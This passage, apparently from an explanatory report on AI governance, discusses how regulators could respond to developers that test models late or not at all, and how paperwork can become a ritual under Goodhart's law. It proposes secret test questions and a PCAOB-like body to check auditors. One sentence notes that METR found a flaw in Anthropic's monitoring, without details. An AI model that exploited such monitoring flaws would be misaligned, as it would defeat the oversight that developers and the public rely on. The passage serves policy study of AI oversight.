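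The response can match the failure. In the example, the two developers that tested late could get a public warning and a deadline for their next release. The three models without any outside test could lose eligibility for government contracts until an assessor had examined them. If a developer leaves a serious problem unresolved, Charnock and colleagues recommend raising it with the developer's board, then with a government body.

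### Can reporting become a ritual?

Companies may learn to produce good paperwork instead of safe models. Brundage and colleagues share this worry and cite Goodhart's law, the observation that people who have to meet a target tend to improve the measurement rather than what it is meant to measure. If reviewers count tests, a developer has a reason to commission the quickest qualifying test from the most lenient assessor it can find.

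Assessors could choose what to examine and keep their test questions secret, so that a company can't prepare only for the test. Inspectors of nuclear sites and food factories make unannounced visits for the same reason. An assessor with real access can also discover problems the company didn't know about, which is hard to do with forms. METR, for example, found a flaw in Anthropic's monitoring.

Someone also has to check the auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend a body like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal. That board inspects financial audits and can punish firms that do them badly. A similar body for AI could test an audit by giving a second team the same access and checking whether it reaches the same conclusions.

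Such oversight would not remove the problem. In 2023 the American board's inspectors found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence in about 46% of the audits inspected, although the inspectors had deliberately selected many of the riskier ones. An AI equivalent would need the power to bar bad auditors, because a developer could otherwise use the published inspection results to find a lenient one.
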